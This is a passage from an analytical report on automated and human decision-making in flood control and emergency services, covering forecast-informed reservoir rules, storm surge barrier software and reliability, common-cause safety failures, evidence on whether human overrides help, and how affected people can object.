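### From simulation to a signed manual

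The next stage is virtual operation, in which engineers calculate releases from live forecasts while the dam follows its existing rule. *Real-time Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a 2017 Mock Operations Test* describes such a trial of the ensemble method at Lake Mendocino. Like silent running in a dispatch centre, virtual operation can show whether the data arrive on time and whether staff could carry out the recommended releases. The engineers have to track how much water the lake would hold if those releases had been made, because the real lake soon holds a different amount.

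Operators need a temporary deviation to try a new rule on the real lake. In the Corps' South Pacific Division, which covers California, a minor planned deviation may change the lake level by up to two feet or the storage by up to 5 percent of capacity, which is 5,825 acre-feet at Lake Mendocino. It normally lasts no more than ten days. Anything larger is a major deviation, for which the applicants must assess the risk and uncertainty and carry out some environmental review.

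The steering committee asked for 11,650 acre-feet, exactly 10 percent of capacity and twice the minor limit. Its main evidence was the *Preliminary viability assessment of Lake Mendocino forecast informed reservoir operations* (2017), which found the idea promising but did not settle how operators would carry it out.

| Step | Date | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | 2017 | Steering committee |
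| First major deviation | November 2018, for one year | Corps' South Pacific Division |
| Second major deviation | 2020 water year | Corps |
| Final assessment | December 2020 | Steering committee |
| Further major deviations | 2021 to 2026 water years | Corps |
| Revised manual | October 2025 | Corps |

The date of the first approval comes from Delaney, Konieczki and colleagues (2020), in *A Risk-Based Decision Support System for Flood Operations of Lake Mendocino*, and the name of the approving office from Coleman (2019), in *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*.

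The committee included Sonoma Water and the forecast scientists, so it was not a neutral judge. Three outside experts reviewed the final assessment, although one worked for another district of the Corps. The Corps was a stronger check because it could refuse permission or limit the extra water.

The first two winters happened to include a fairly wet water year, 2019, and the third driest in 127 years, 2020. The more than 11,000 acre-feet saved in the second winter mattered in the drought that followed, when the lake fell to about 12,500 acre-feet, according to CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines*. On its project page, CW3E credits the saved water with helping keep the lake from running dry in 2021 and 2022. It puts the total gain from 2017 to March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet, nearly half the lake's capacity.

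The project's partners produced these figures, which necessarily depend on an estimate of what the lake would otherwise have held. Still, the evidence that the method saves water is strong. Real operation provides much less evidence about extreme floods. The chance of at least one 200-year flood in the eight winters from 2019 to 2026 was about 4 percent, so the case that the new rule is safe in such a flood still depends on simulation.

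The South Pacific Division discourages repeated major deviations unless those involved are working toward a new manual. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) describes the revised manual as the first change to the flood rules in the dam's 66-year history. In June 2026, CW3E listed the new rule as permanent and the manual as the first at any Corps reservoir to formally authorise forecast-informed decision-making. At Lake Sonoma, the other large reservoir in the basin, operators still use forecasts under a temporary deviation, and Sonoma Water hopes for a new manual by 2030.

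### Oroville and New Bullards Bar

Lake Mendocino's managers wanted more water without more flood risk, but the managers of Lake Oroville and New Bullards Bar Reservoir, further east, mainly want smaller floods. These two reservoirs lie on the Feather and Yuba rivers, which meet at Marysville and Yuba City. In *Yuba-Feather FIRO Final Viability Assessment*, Ralph, James and colleagues (2025) examined whether better forecasts could reduce flood risk there.

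Operators could use forecasts to release water before long storms like those of 1986 and 1997, which could help lower flood peaks downstream, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. This conclusion comes from simulations with historical forecasts, storage and river flows.

At New Bullards Bar, the full benefit also depends on a spillway that hasn't been built, whereas Oroville's spillway is already large enough. The present gates at New Bullards Bar are too high for operators to release enough water early, and the planned spillway's gates would be 31.5 feet lower. Its design was complete by March 2025, but the owner, Yuba Water Agency, was still looking for grants and expected to start building in 2027 at the earliest. A temporary deviation before it is built could test the forecasts and the coordination between the two dams, but not the planned releases.

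The Corps sets the flood rules for both dams but owns neither. In March 2025, the owners were working with the Corps on new manuals, and the assessment was only one of the things the Corps would consider.

### Checking the Maeslant barrier's software

The Maeslant barrier's software had to be ready for the first dangerous storm, so the engineers couldn't introduce a new decision method gradually over several winters. The software determines when the barrier should close and open, and sends commands to a second computer system that operates the valves, pumps and motors.

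Tretmans, Wijbrans and Chaudron (2001), in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods*, describe how the developers used mathematics to check the design. They wrote the software's functions in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. The closing rule makes a simple example. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, the barrier closes if the predicted water level is above 3 metres near Rotterdam or above 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. In logical notation, with R and D for the two predicted levels, this is

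close ⇔ (R > 3.0) ∨ (D > 2.9),

where ⇔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". Writing the rule this way makes gaps easier to see. For instance, it gives no answer when the prediction for Dordrecht is missing and the one for Rotterdam is 2.8 metres. A programmer who met that case while writing code might settle it without telling anybody.

The developers used a different method, called model checking, for the messages between the two computer systems. Engineers describe each system as a series of steps, and a program called Spin checks every order in which the steps could occur. It reports any order that leads to a forbidden result, such as both systems waiting forever for each other's reply. If two systems each take ten steps, there are 184,756 orders, far more than a person would think to test.

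These methods exposed unclear requirements and errors in the message exchange while they were still easy to correct. But the developers translated the specification into code by hand and did not prove that the code matched it. *A Formal Verification Study on the Rotterdam Storm Surge Barrier* (Madlener, Smetsers and van Eekelen, 2010) later compared part of the code with its specification and found discrepancies. The developers therefore still needed ordinary testing, including simulated storms. Formal methods also can't show that the sea-level forecast is accurate, that 3 metres is the right threshold, or that a valve will open.

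#### How often the barrier might fail

The original requirement allowed the barrier to fail to close at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. A reassessment around 2006 put the failure rate closer to one in ten, because engineers had looked more closely at how the barrier's parts, software and staff could fail. After improvements to the equipment and the organisation, the accepted standard became one in 100.

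Suppose a dangerous storm comes once every ten years. A failure rate of one in ten storms would then mean one failure per century on average. A rate of one in 100 would mean one failure in 1,000 years, and a rate of one in 1,000 would mean one in 10,000 years.

Rijkswaterstaat closes the barrier once a year as a test, before the storm season. Staff can check that the gates float out of their docks, fill with water and sink into place, which takes up to two hours. They may also find a jammed valve or mud on the sill. But they know the date in advance and the sea is usually calm, so the test doesn't show how the gates would perform in storm waves or how staff would deal with a power cut at night.

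Test closures also provide little evidence about rare failures. The table shows the probability of 25 successful closures in a row at each failure rate, assuming the closures are independent.

| True failure rate | Probability of 25 successes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

Twenty-five successes would be some evidence against a failure rate of one in ten, but they could hardly distinguish one in 100 from one in 1,000. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100. Rijkswaterstaat therefore calculates the risk with a model of the barrier and uses the results to decide which parts to test, repair or replace. A team also stands by when flooding is likely and can step in if something breaks.

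The assumption of independence is doubtful in a run of storms. In early 2022, three severe storms hit the Dutch coast within four days. Bakker and Rovers (2024), in *Twin storms and the performance of storm surge barriers*, point out that minor damage during one closure could leave the barrier out of action for the next. Even a single storm may require two closures if the barrier has to open at low tide in between. A yearly test can't reveal this risk, because staff have plenty of time for repairs afterwards.

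### When the safeguards fail together

Taum Sauk is a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that stores energy by pumping water to a hilltop reservoir. Sensors measured the water level, and a computer was supposed to stop the pumps when the reservoir was full. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after it was full. Water poured over the wall and washed away part of the embankment, and the reservoir emptied in about half an hour. The flood destroyed the house of a park superintendent, whose family survived.

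The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates such plants in the United States, investigated and found that the pipes holding the level sensors had come loose and shifted, so the sensors read several feet too low. Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them, but they sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, so the reservoir could overflow without triggering them. The plant's staff had known since the autumn that the readings were wrong. They had lowered the operating level as a precaution but put off the repair.

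A surveyor could have exposed the fault in the backup by comparing the height of the probes with that of the lowest point of the wall. Testing each probe's electronics would not have revealed it, because a probe can work perfectly in the wrong place. The computer could also have detected that the sensors were drifting by comparing the amount of water pumped with the rise in the reported level. The reservoir had no overflow spillway, which would have been the best independent safeguard because it needs no sensors, software or electricity.

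Adding a second probe gives much less protection if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each probe fails to stop the pumps once in 100 times. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a tenth of each probe's failures come from a shared cause, such as an error in the drawing that gives the height for both. The probability that both fail is then

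0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011,

or about once in 925 times. This is nearly eleven times the figure for independent probes, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third probe at the same height would barely improve it.

The flood gates at Braskereidfoss, a power station on the Glomma river in Norway, should have opened automatically as the river rose during Storm Hans on 9 August 2023, but they did not open in time. The water flooded the power station and flowed over the dam, and later that day it broke through part of the embankment.

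To check for this kind of fault, staff can feed a false high-water reading into the control system and see whether the gates move. Opening the gates from the control room tests the motors but bypasses the automatic controls. Staff should repeat the test with the station's normal power supply switched off, since a flood may cut it. A separate water-level alarm, with its own sensor and battery, could also warn a duty officer when the river is high and the gates haven't moved. It would have to sound early enough for someone to reach the gates and open them by hand before the station flooded.

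## Who may override the system, and whether overriding helps

Staff override a system either because it has failed, as the gates at Braskereidfoss did, or because they disagree with it. Taking over from a failed system helps if staff notice the failure in time, but overruling a working one helps only if they are right more often than the system in the cases they pick. Researchers have seldom measured this, and their results conflict. Swedish ambulance dispatchers probably made worse choices when they overrode their software, whereas river forecasters in California and Nevada did better than machine-learning models.

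### Four ways to share control

People and automation can share control in four ways, which differ in what happens if staff do nothing.

| Arrangement | If staff do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Nothing moves | Sending an ambulance in Uppsala |
| The system acts unless someone vetoes it in time | The system's choice takes effect | Ross River Dam's gates in automatic mode |
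| People act, and automation is the backup | The automation acts at a set limit | Eastern Scheldt barrier |
| Automation acts, and people are the backup | The action goes ahead unless the automation has failed | Maeslant barrier |

Someone with a veto has to judge whether a decision is good, while a backup mainly watches for malfunctions. The same people may do both.

Suppose that software misses one in 20 of the occasions when a gate should close, that staff also miss one in 20, and that their mistakes are independent. If closing the gate requires both the software's recommendation and a person's approval, the gate will stay open on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of those occasions. If either can close it alone, it will stay open on 0.05² = 0.25 percent.

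Requiring software and staff to agree before closing a flood gate reduces unnecessary closures but increases missed ones. If each would independently close the gate unnecessarily on one calm day in 20, requiring both to agree cuts unnecessary closures to 0.25 percent of calm days, while letting either act alone raises them to 9.75 percent. Requiring approval therefore suits decisions where a wrong action does more harm than a missed one. It suits a storm surge barrier poorly, because a missed closure can flood a city and an unnecessary one mostly delays ships.

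Both results depend on staff judging independently of the software. Staff who approve whatever appears on the screen prevent no errors, and staff who wait for the software to warn them are a poor backup.

### The night of 21 December 2023

Storm Pia tested the two Dutch barriers on the same night. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the Dutch government's report on the storm, describes the Maeslant barrier's first automatic closure at its normal threshold since it opened in the 1990s.

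The Maeslant barrier's software paged the operational team at about one in the morning. Two hours later, team members were in place on both banks and at the smaller Hartel barrier. The software scheduled both barriers to close at 20:10. The port received a first warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30, which gave the port authority two hours to clear the channel. The signals at the Maeslant barrier turned red at 18:30.

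The gates floated out at 20:10, as planned. They began to sink half an hour later and were on the bottom by about 21:30. The software controlled the whole closure. The team was there to watch and to step in if the software stopped working or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but neither happened. By about 02:00 the river had risen higher than the falling sea. The gates were afloat again by 04:00, and ships could pass by 05:00.

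At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, staff close the gates, and an automatic system closes them if the staff fail to. At 10:11 one day, an automatic message warned staff of an expected peak of 3.20 metres that evening, above the closing level of 3 metres. They gathered at the barrier and prepared to close it.

The staff's main difficulty was deciding when to reopen the barrier. The gates can open only when the sea is lower than the water inside, and staff aim to close them while the inner basin is still low. The storm kept the next low tide unusually high, so for a long time staff didn't know whether they could open the gates then or would have to keep them shut through a second high tide. The sea eventually dropped slightly below the inside level, and they opened the gates as usual.

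Both arrangements worked, but one night is little evidence about which is more reliable. The forecasts suggest why the Dutch might want a computer to decide whether to close the Maeslant barrier. At 10:00 that morning, government forecasters predicted that the water at Rotterdam would reach 3.00 metres with the barrier open, which is exactly the closing level. Their standard allows errors of up to 65 centimetres. A person who had to approve closing the entrance to Europe's largest port on that forecast might well have waited for the next one.

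Nobody can know how high the water at Rotterdam would have risen without the closure, but the prediction was probably about right, because the water on the sea side, at Hook of Holland, reached 3.13 metres, 3 centimetres above the forecast.

The team could have stopped the closure, but it would have needed a good reason to think the software was wrong. If the team had only the forecast the software was using, it could check that the software was following its rule but not whether the forecast was accurate. An independent forecast or a gauge reading that conflicted with that forecast would have given the team grounds to intervene.

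### Whether dispatchers' overrides helped

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers made the final choice in every shortage and followed the tool's recommendation in 80.9 percent of them. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have raised the share of shortages in which the sickest patient went first from 68.3 to 72.2 percent.

These figures show how much better the tool's choice was in the cases where dispatchers overrode it. Let f be the share of correct decisions when dispatchers followed the tool. In the other 19.1 percent of shortages, let d be the share in which the dispatcher's choice was correct and t the share in which the tool's choice would have been. Then

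0.809f + 0.191d = 0.683
0.809f + 0.191t = 0.722

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.191(t − d) = 0.039, so t − d ≈ 0.20. When dispatchers overrode the tool, its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

A rough estimate of how often the tool and the dispatchers were each right requires the further assumption that the overridden shortages were typical. Most shortages involved two patients. One choice was right and the other wrong, unless the patients had equal early warning scores, in which case either choice counted as correct. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 percent of the time, which implies ties in about 11 percent of pairs. If the assumption holds, the tool was right in about 66 percent of the overridden shortages and the dispatchers in about 46 percent, which is worse than choosing at random.

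But there were only about 126 overrides. The 20-point gap has a rough 95 percent interval of about 4 to 36 points, and accounting for missing vital signs would widen it.

#### Which recommendations dispatchers rejected

The figures don't suggest that dispatchers overrode the tool mainly when its advice was poor. Dispatchers in the control group, who couldn't see the tool's choice, made the same choice in 54.0 percent of shortages. Showing it to dispatchers raised this to 80.9 percent, so it changed about 27 decisions in every 100. It also produced 5.8 more correct decisions in every 100, or about 22 more for every 100 decisions it changed.

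In the cases where dispatchers still overrode the tool, its advantage was nearly the same, at 20 points. It should have been much smaller if they had been good at spotting poor advice. Dispatchers seem to have had little sense of which recommendations to reject, though with so few overrides this is only suggestive.

Dispatchers also made almost no use of the tool's confidence marks. The recommended patient was the sickest in 78.5 percent of cases marked red, for higher confidence, and 67.4 percent of those marked orange, for lower. Yet dispatchers followed the recommendation in 81.7 percent of red cases and 80.3 percent of orange ones.

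Spangler and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every red mark but made the same decisions they actually made on orange ones. They would have been correct in 71.8 percent of decisions, achieving most of the gain from full compliance. Dispatchers would have kept their discretion in roughly half of all shortages. If the estimate is right, a service could gain a good deal by asking staff for a reason only when they reject a red mark.

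Compliance may also have fallen during the trial. The estimated decline in the odds of following the tool was about 2 percent a month, though it was not statistically significant. Over 46 months, that would take compliance from roughly 87 to 73 percent.

#### Why the result doesn't settle the matter

The analysis measures every decision against the patients' vital signs, but dispatchers may have known things that vital signs don't show. A nurse might have told them that she suspected a stroke, or that a patient was in severe pain or alone and frightened. Sending the ambulance to such a patient could be a good decision even if the trial counts it as an error.

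Using the early warning score as the measure also favours the tool somewhat, because Spangler and colleagues weighted the tool's score to behave like it, while nobody asked the dispatchers to aim for it. The trial's second analysis isn't neutral either, because it used the outcomes that the model predicts.

The estimate for full compliance assumes that each patient's score would have been the same if the ambulance had come earlier or later, but patients whom dispatchers passed over waited longer before a crew measured their vital signs. The researchers also added this analysis after the trial.

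In a better test, dispatchers would record their reason for each override as they made it. Clinicians could then review the calls without knowing which patient the tool had chosen, and judge which patient should have had priority. If they agreed with overrides for suspected stroke but not with those made for no stated reason, the service would know which ones to encourage.

### Forecasters who correct the model

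Human judgement has done better in flood forecasting. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with the actual forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose staff run a traditional hydrological model and correct it as they go. The science magazine Eos reports that the comparison covered river forecasts for 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, made 1 to 96 hours ahead.

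The center's forecasts were consistently better than those of the machine-learning models, both in general and for flood alerts. The test favoured the models, because the researchers gave them the weather that actually occurred, while the center had to rely on weather forecasts with known biases. According to Eos, the models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly after that. Forecasters can recognise when a model has gone wrong or its input is poor, and adjust for it.

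This is good evidence that the center shouldn't replace its present system with the models in the study, but weaker evidence that the forecasters' corrections caused the advantage, because the two sets of forecasts also came from different kinds of model. To isolate the human contribution, researchers would have to save the hydrological model's output before anyone corrected it and score both versions against what the river did. The study also doesn't test overriding machine-learning forecasts, because the forecasters were correcting the hydrological model's output.

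Another comparison found nearly the opposite pattern. *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* compared a neural network with official US flood forecasts, which experts also produce with a physics-based model. The experts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that. The two studies used different machine-learning models, so both results may be correct. To find out whether its forecasters add value, a service would have to test them against the model it planned to use.

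Forecasters get better feedback on their overrides than dispatchers do. A forecaster who raises tomorrow's predicted river level finds out the next day whether that was right, and makes many such corrections in a career, whereas a dispatcher who puts one patient ahead of another rarely learns how ill the second patient was. This may explain why forecasters seem better at knowing when to distrust a model, although neither study tested that explanation.

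### Discretion at the dam

Dam operators get plenty of feedback about ordinary days but very little about major floods, which can bias their judgement over time. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans*, using a computer model based on Lake Mendocino. They simulated three behaviours, alone and in combination: following the formal rules strictly, relying on rules of thumb drawn from experience, and using forecasts to prepare.

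The simulation came closest to Lake Mendocino's real history when operators followed the rule curve but gave extra weight to severe events they remembered, a tendency psychologists call salience bias. Those events are mostly droughts. An operator who remembers a dry lake may keep a little more water whenever the rules allow it. Each decision can be reasonable, but over the years the reservoir becomes better prepared for drought and more vulnerable to flood. In the simulations, using forecasts could reduce this effect.

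Gautam and colleagues did not interview operators or observe them at work. A model can reproduce past lake levels without capturing the reasons for them, and pressure from water users might have produced the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that a service should review many years of overrides together, because a bias too small to notice in one decision can matter a good deal when it always shifts decisions in the same direction.

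#### Wivenhoe Dam

The flood in Brisbane, Australia, in January 2011 shows how hard it can be to judge an operator's use of discretion afterwards. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of the city, stores drinking water and holds back floods. Its manual gave the flood engineers four strategies. When the lake was only slightly above full, their main aim was to avoid disrupting rural areas downstream, for example by flooding bridges. As the lake rose, protecting the city took priority. Once they predicted the lake would pass 74 metres, the dam's safety came first.

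The engineers had to choose a strategy by predicting the lake level from the best available forecasts of rain and river flow. Each strategy left them some discretion over how much water to release. The senior engineer could also depart from the procedures after trying to consult senior officials.

The lake passed 74 metres, and on 11 January the engineers had to make very large releases while Brisbane was already flooding. Thousands of homes and businesses went under water. Critics argued that the engineers should have released more water in the days before, when forecasters were predicting heavy rain. The engineers had based their releases mainly on rain that had already fallen.

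The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry found in its 2012 final report that the engineers had breached the manual in how they chose their strategies. But a hydrologist who advised the inquiry thought the engineers had come close to the best result possible under the manual.

In 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held SunWater, the state of Queensland and the dam's owner, Seqwater, liable for negligence in a class action by thousands of flood victims. In 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the finding against Seqwater, ruling that the victims had not proved that Seqwater was negligent.

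Two courts with years of expert evidence to draw on reached opposite conclusions about the same decisions. Part of the difficulty was that the manual told engineers to use the best forecasts available but left them to decide how far to trust a rain forecast. Ross River Dam's current plan leaves less room for judgement and dispute, because a reviewer can check the gate records to see whether operators ever released less than the table requires.

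### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics think that a right to override can do harm even when nobody misuses it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made with no human involvement, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

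Much of that evidence concerns automation bias. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations may not help, since several studies found that they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

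People also override good advice. American judges often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so their discretion added racial bias.

Green next argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none. It reassures the public, which makes a poor tool easier to adopt, and it shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though by his own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the officers.

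He also sees a contradiction in defending a tool by saying that staff are free to ignore it. A tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them. In Copenhagen, letting staff ignore cardiac arrest alerts protected patients from false alarms, but it may also have deprived the service of most of the benefit of the true ones.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would then need public review and approval. If staff would have to correct a tool constantly, the agency should improve it or do without it.

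#### How well the argument fits dispatch and flood control

The Swedish trial supports part of this argument. Dispatchers seem to have made their decisions worse by overriding the system, but they also often accepted bad advice. On the rough estimate above, about two-thirds of their wrong decisions came from following a wrong recommendation. That could be automation bias, or they may have had no information that would have shown the recommendation was wrong.

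Poor overrides reduced the tool's benefit, but dispatchers who had it still did better than those without it. A trial like this is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

The argument is weaker where people serve as a backup, because noticing that a gate hasn't moved is much easier than judging whether a prediction is too high. But Green cites earlier research showing that people lose skills when a machine does most of the work. The Maeslant team has to guard against that because it gets so little practice.

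Green himself mentions a partial exception. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Knowing what made that possible would be useful, because a dispatch centre might be able to create the same conditions.

### When oversight can work

One reply to Green is to state what effective oversight requires and check each system against it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues say must all hold for oversight to be effective. Overseers must be able to intervene (causal power) and know enough to recognise a risk and reduce it (epistemic access). They must also be in command of themselves, for example not exhausted (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

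The Swedish dispatchers could send the ambulance to either patient, and there is no reason to doubt their motives, but they seem not to have known when the tool was likely to be wrong. Giving them more authority would not fix that, but giving them feedback on past overrides might.

Faas and colleagues also ran workshops that show how an oversight job can become unworkable. They asked experts to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading tests is very different from dispatching ambulances, but staff at the Welsh critical care desk expected the same problem if software gave them a list of proposed dispatches.

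Green would accept some of this. He lists measures that might help, such as asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's decision, or requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. But he doubts whether any of them can fully solve the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms for their better predictions and then ask people, who predict less well, to correct them.

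#### Rationing overrides

Another approach is to limit the number of overrides so that staff save them for the cases that matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how an ideal decision-maker would use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of decisions. This decision-maker would override only if the immediate gain were at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later.

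Suppose someone has one override and two decisions left. Saving the override for the last decision can be expected to bring the average gain, so using it now is better only if it would gain more than that. The average gain is 5 in both cases below.

| | Steady gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gains from an override | 0 (50%) or 10 (50%) | 0 (50%), 2 (45%) or 82 (5%) |
| Bar with two decisions left | 5 | 5 |
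| Chance of overriding now | 50% | 5% |
| Bar with three decisions left | 7.5 | 8.85 |

Using the override at the first real opportunity makes sense when gains are steady, but waiting is better when most gains are small and a few are huge. In both cases, the minimum gain that justifies an override falls as the end approaches, because fewer chances to override remain. Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply this minimum by ten, so the decisions would not change. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the ideal decision-maker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size.

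They compare the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted placements that broke it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to place a household in a shelter against the usual rule when more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. An increase of about four exits was associated with 19 percent lower odds of such an override.

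This fits the model, since an override has less of a downside when places are free, but it also fits many simpler accounts of how people deal with scarcity. The odds of either kind of override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues point out that staffing and the weekend's backlog could explain this difference.

The model has an important gap as a reply to Green, because it assumes that the decision-maker can see exactly how much each override would gain. Green doubts that people have this ability, and the Swedish dispatchers seem to have lacked it. If they did choose their overrides almost at random, a limit that halved the number would raise correct decisions by about 2 percentage points simply by reducing overrides, whichever ones they kept.

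A strict limit on overrides would also be hard to defend in a dispatch centre. A dispatcher who had used up the night's overrides might have to send an ambulance to one patient while knowing that another needed it more. Requiring dispatchers to give a reason after a certain number of overrides would discourage careless ones without forbidding necessary ones.

Dam operators can hold back only a limited amount of water to protect people downstream, because doing so uses up flood space they may need for the next storm.

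## How affected people object before, during and after a decision

Staff can override a dispatch tool or a table of floodgate settings on the spot, but a caller or a farmer downstream has to persuade somebody who can, or go to court. Objecting before the decision can change the rule, objecting during it can occasionally stop the action, and objecting afterwards can bring an explanation or money.

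| Route | Who can use it | What it can change | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment, environmental review | Anyone who hears of the proposal | The rule | People who move in later |
| Council review of a technology | Residents and groups | Whether and how the service may use it | Everyone, if nobody submits the technology for review |
| Repeat call, clinical escalation | Caller, bystander or crew | One patient's priority | Patients who are alone and can't call |
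| Urgent court application | Anyone with a legal interest and a lawyer | Whether the action goes ahead | Anyone with only minutes to spare |
| Complaint | Patient or family | An apology, sometimes a procedure | People who don't know what went wrong |
| Inquest | The coroner, with the family taking part | The official account of a death | Injured survivors |
| Audit | The auditor, who chooses the subject | Policy | Individuals who want a remedy |
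| Compensation claim | Owners, patients or families | Who pays for the harm | People who can't prove the cause |

### Before the rule takes effect

When the Corps writes a new water control plan for a dam, residents can speak at the public meeting and comment on the draft. A major change also requires an environmental review, which compares the alternatives and their effects. If the review is inadequate, a court can send it back to the agency. But the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires these reviews, doesn't oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much to study.

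Comments are most useful when they contain something engineers can check. A resident of Cloverdale, for example, could have pointed to the 2 percent rise in expected flood damage there under one of the methods simulated for Lake Mendocino. Few people would find that figure in a long engineering report, and people who buy a house there ten years later will have had no chance to comment.

#### Fire companies in New York

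Closing a fire company (an engine or ladder truck with its crew) also determines in advance who will wait longer for help. In the early 1970s, fires in New York rose steeply while the city was short of money. The New York City-Rand Institute, a research group set up by the city and the RAND Corporation, modeled where the fire department should keep its companies. The department drew on this work in late 1972 when it closed six companies and moved seven others. It made many more cuts by 1976.

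The models judged a plan mainly by how quickly the first companies would reach a fire. Deaths and property losses would have been better measures, but the researchers had no reliable way to predict how either depended on the number of companies. To estimate travel distance, they used a square-root law:

average distance ≈ k√(A/n)

Here A is the area of the district, n is the average number of companies free to respond, and k depends on the street pattern.

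Two invented districts each cover 16 square miles, and k = 0.6 in both. The busy district has 16 companies, with an average of 9.6 out on calls, while the quiet one has four, with an average of 0.2 out. The table shows what happens if each district loses one company.

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Companies free, before and after | 6.4 → 5.4 | 3.8 → 2.8 |
| Average distance in miles, before and after | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.23 → 1.43 |
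| Extra distance per call | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Closing a company adds less distance to each trip in the busy district than in the other one. But if calls take equally long in both, the busy district has 48 times as many calls, so the closure adds about 20 times as much total distance there. Which district should lose a company depends on whether the city wants to even out travel distances or keep the total low. One of the institute's models had a setting for the balance between these aims, and choosing that setting was a political decision.

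Residents and the firefighters' unions objected that many of the closures were in poor, mainly Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods, where fires were most frequent. Firefighters there were already overworked, and the nearest truck was often out on another call. Rodrick and Deborah Wallace, the best-known critics of the models, argued that travel time was the wrong measure and that the cuts let fires spread from building to building and helped drive people out of whole districts. Some residents claimed racial discrimination in a federal lawsuit, *Towns v. Beame*, but in 1974 the judge refused to block the closures.

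The modellers replied that the city had already decided to save money, and that they had shown where cuts would add the least delay. Fire companies in the busiest areas were much closer together than elsewhere, so another could usually arrive soon. The department had added companies there in the late 1960s without reducing the existing ones' workload much. The modellers also blamed the fires on causes that fire companies could not remove, such as arson and landlords who abandoned their buildings.

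The modellers' defence is reasonable if the only question was which company to close, but their models could not show that the city should close any. A small rise in average travel time may also include a few very late arrivals, which could cause much of the harm. The Wallaces' larger claim is hard to test because the same neighbourhoods were losing jobs and investment at the time.

In November 1975, residents of Northside in Brooklyn occupied the firehouse of Engine Company 212, which the city was closing to save money. They stayed for more than a year, and the city eventually restored fire service there. This was one of the more successful objections, though it had little to do with the model. Such a long occupation takes a close-knit neighbourhood, and places that had already lost many residents to fire would have found it much harder.

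#### Reviewing technology in Seattle

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires advance review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise social justice concerns. In July 2026 the city's fire department proposed using up to three drones to film fires and rescues. It submitted a draft impact report and scheduled four information sessions, according to the City of Seattle's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire medical and rescue responses* (2026). Residents could read the summary in eight languages and comment until 13 August.

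The drones also need approval from the council and the mayor, according to *Seattle Fire Department wants to start using drones. Here's why* (Duan, 2026). The department consulted the American Civil Liberties Union and the city's civil rights office. Few people came to a public meeting that month, and the department said it had not yet heard from residents. So the review can stop a technology before anyone uses it, but the council may learn little from it about what residents think.

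### While the decision is under way

A patient who is waiting for an ambulance can object by calling again. If the patient has got worse, the new answers may lead to a higher priority. A crew or call-taker can also ask a clinician to reassess the case, which is called clinical escalation. Both routes can work within minutes, but they depend on new facts about the patient. A caller can't use them to argue that the triage rules are unfair. A second call may also repeat a misunderstanding from the first.

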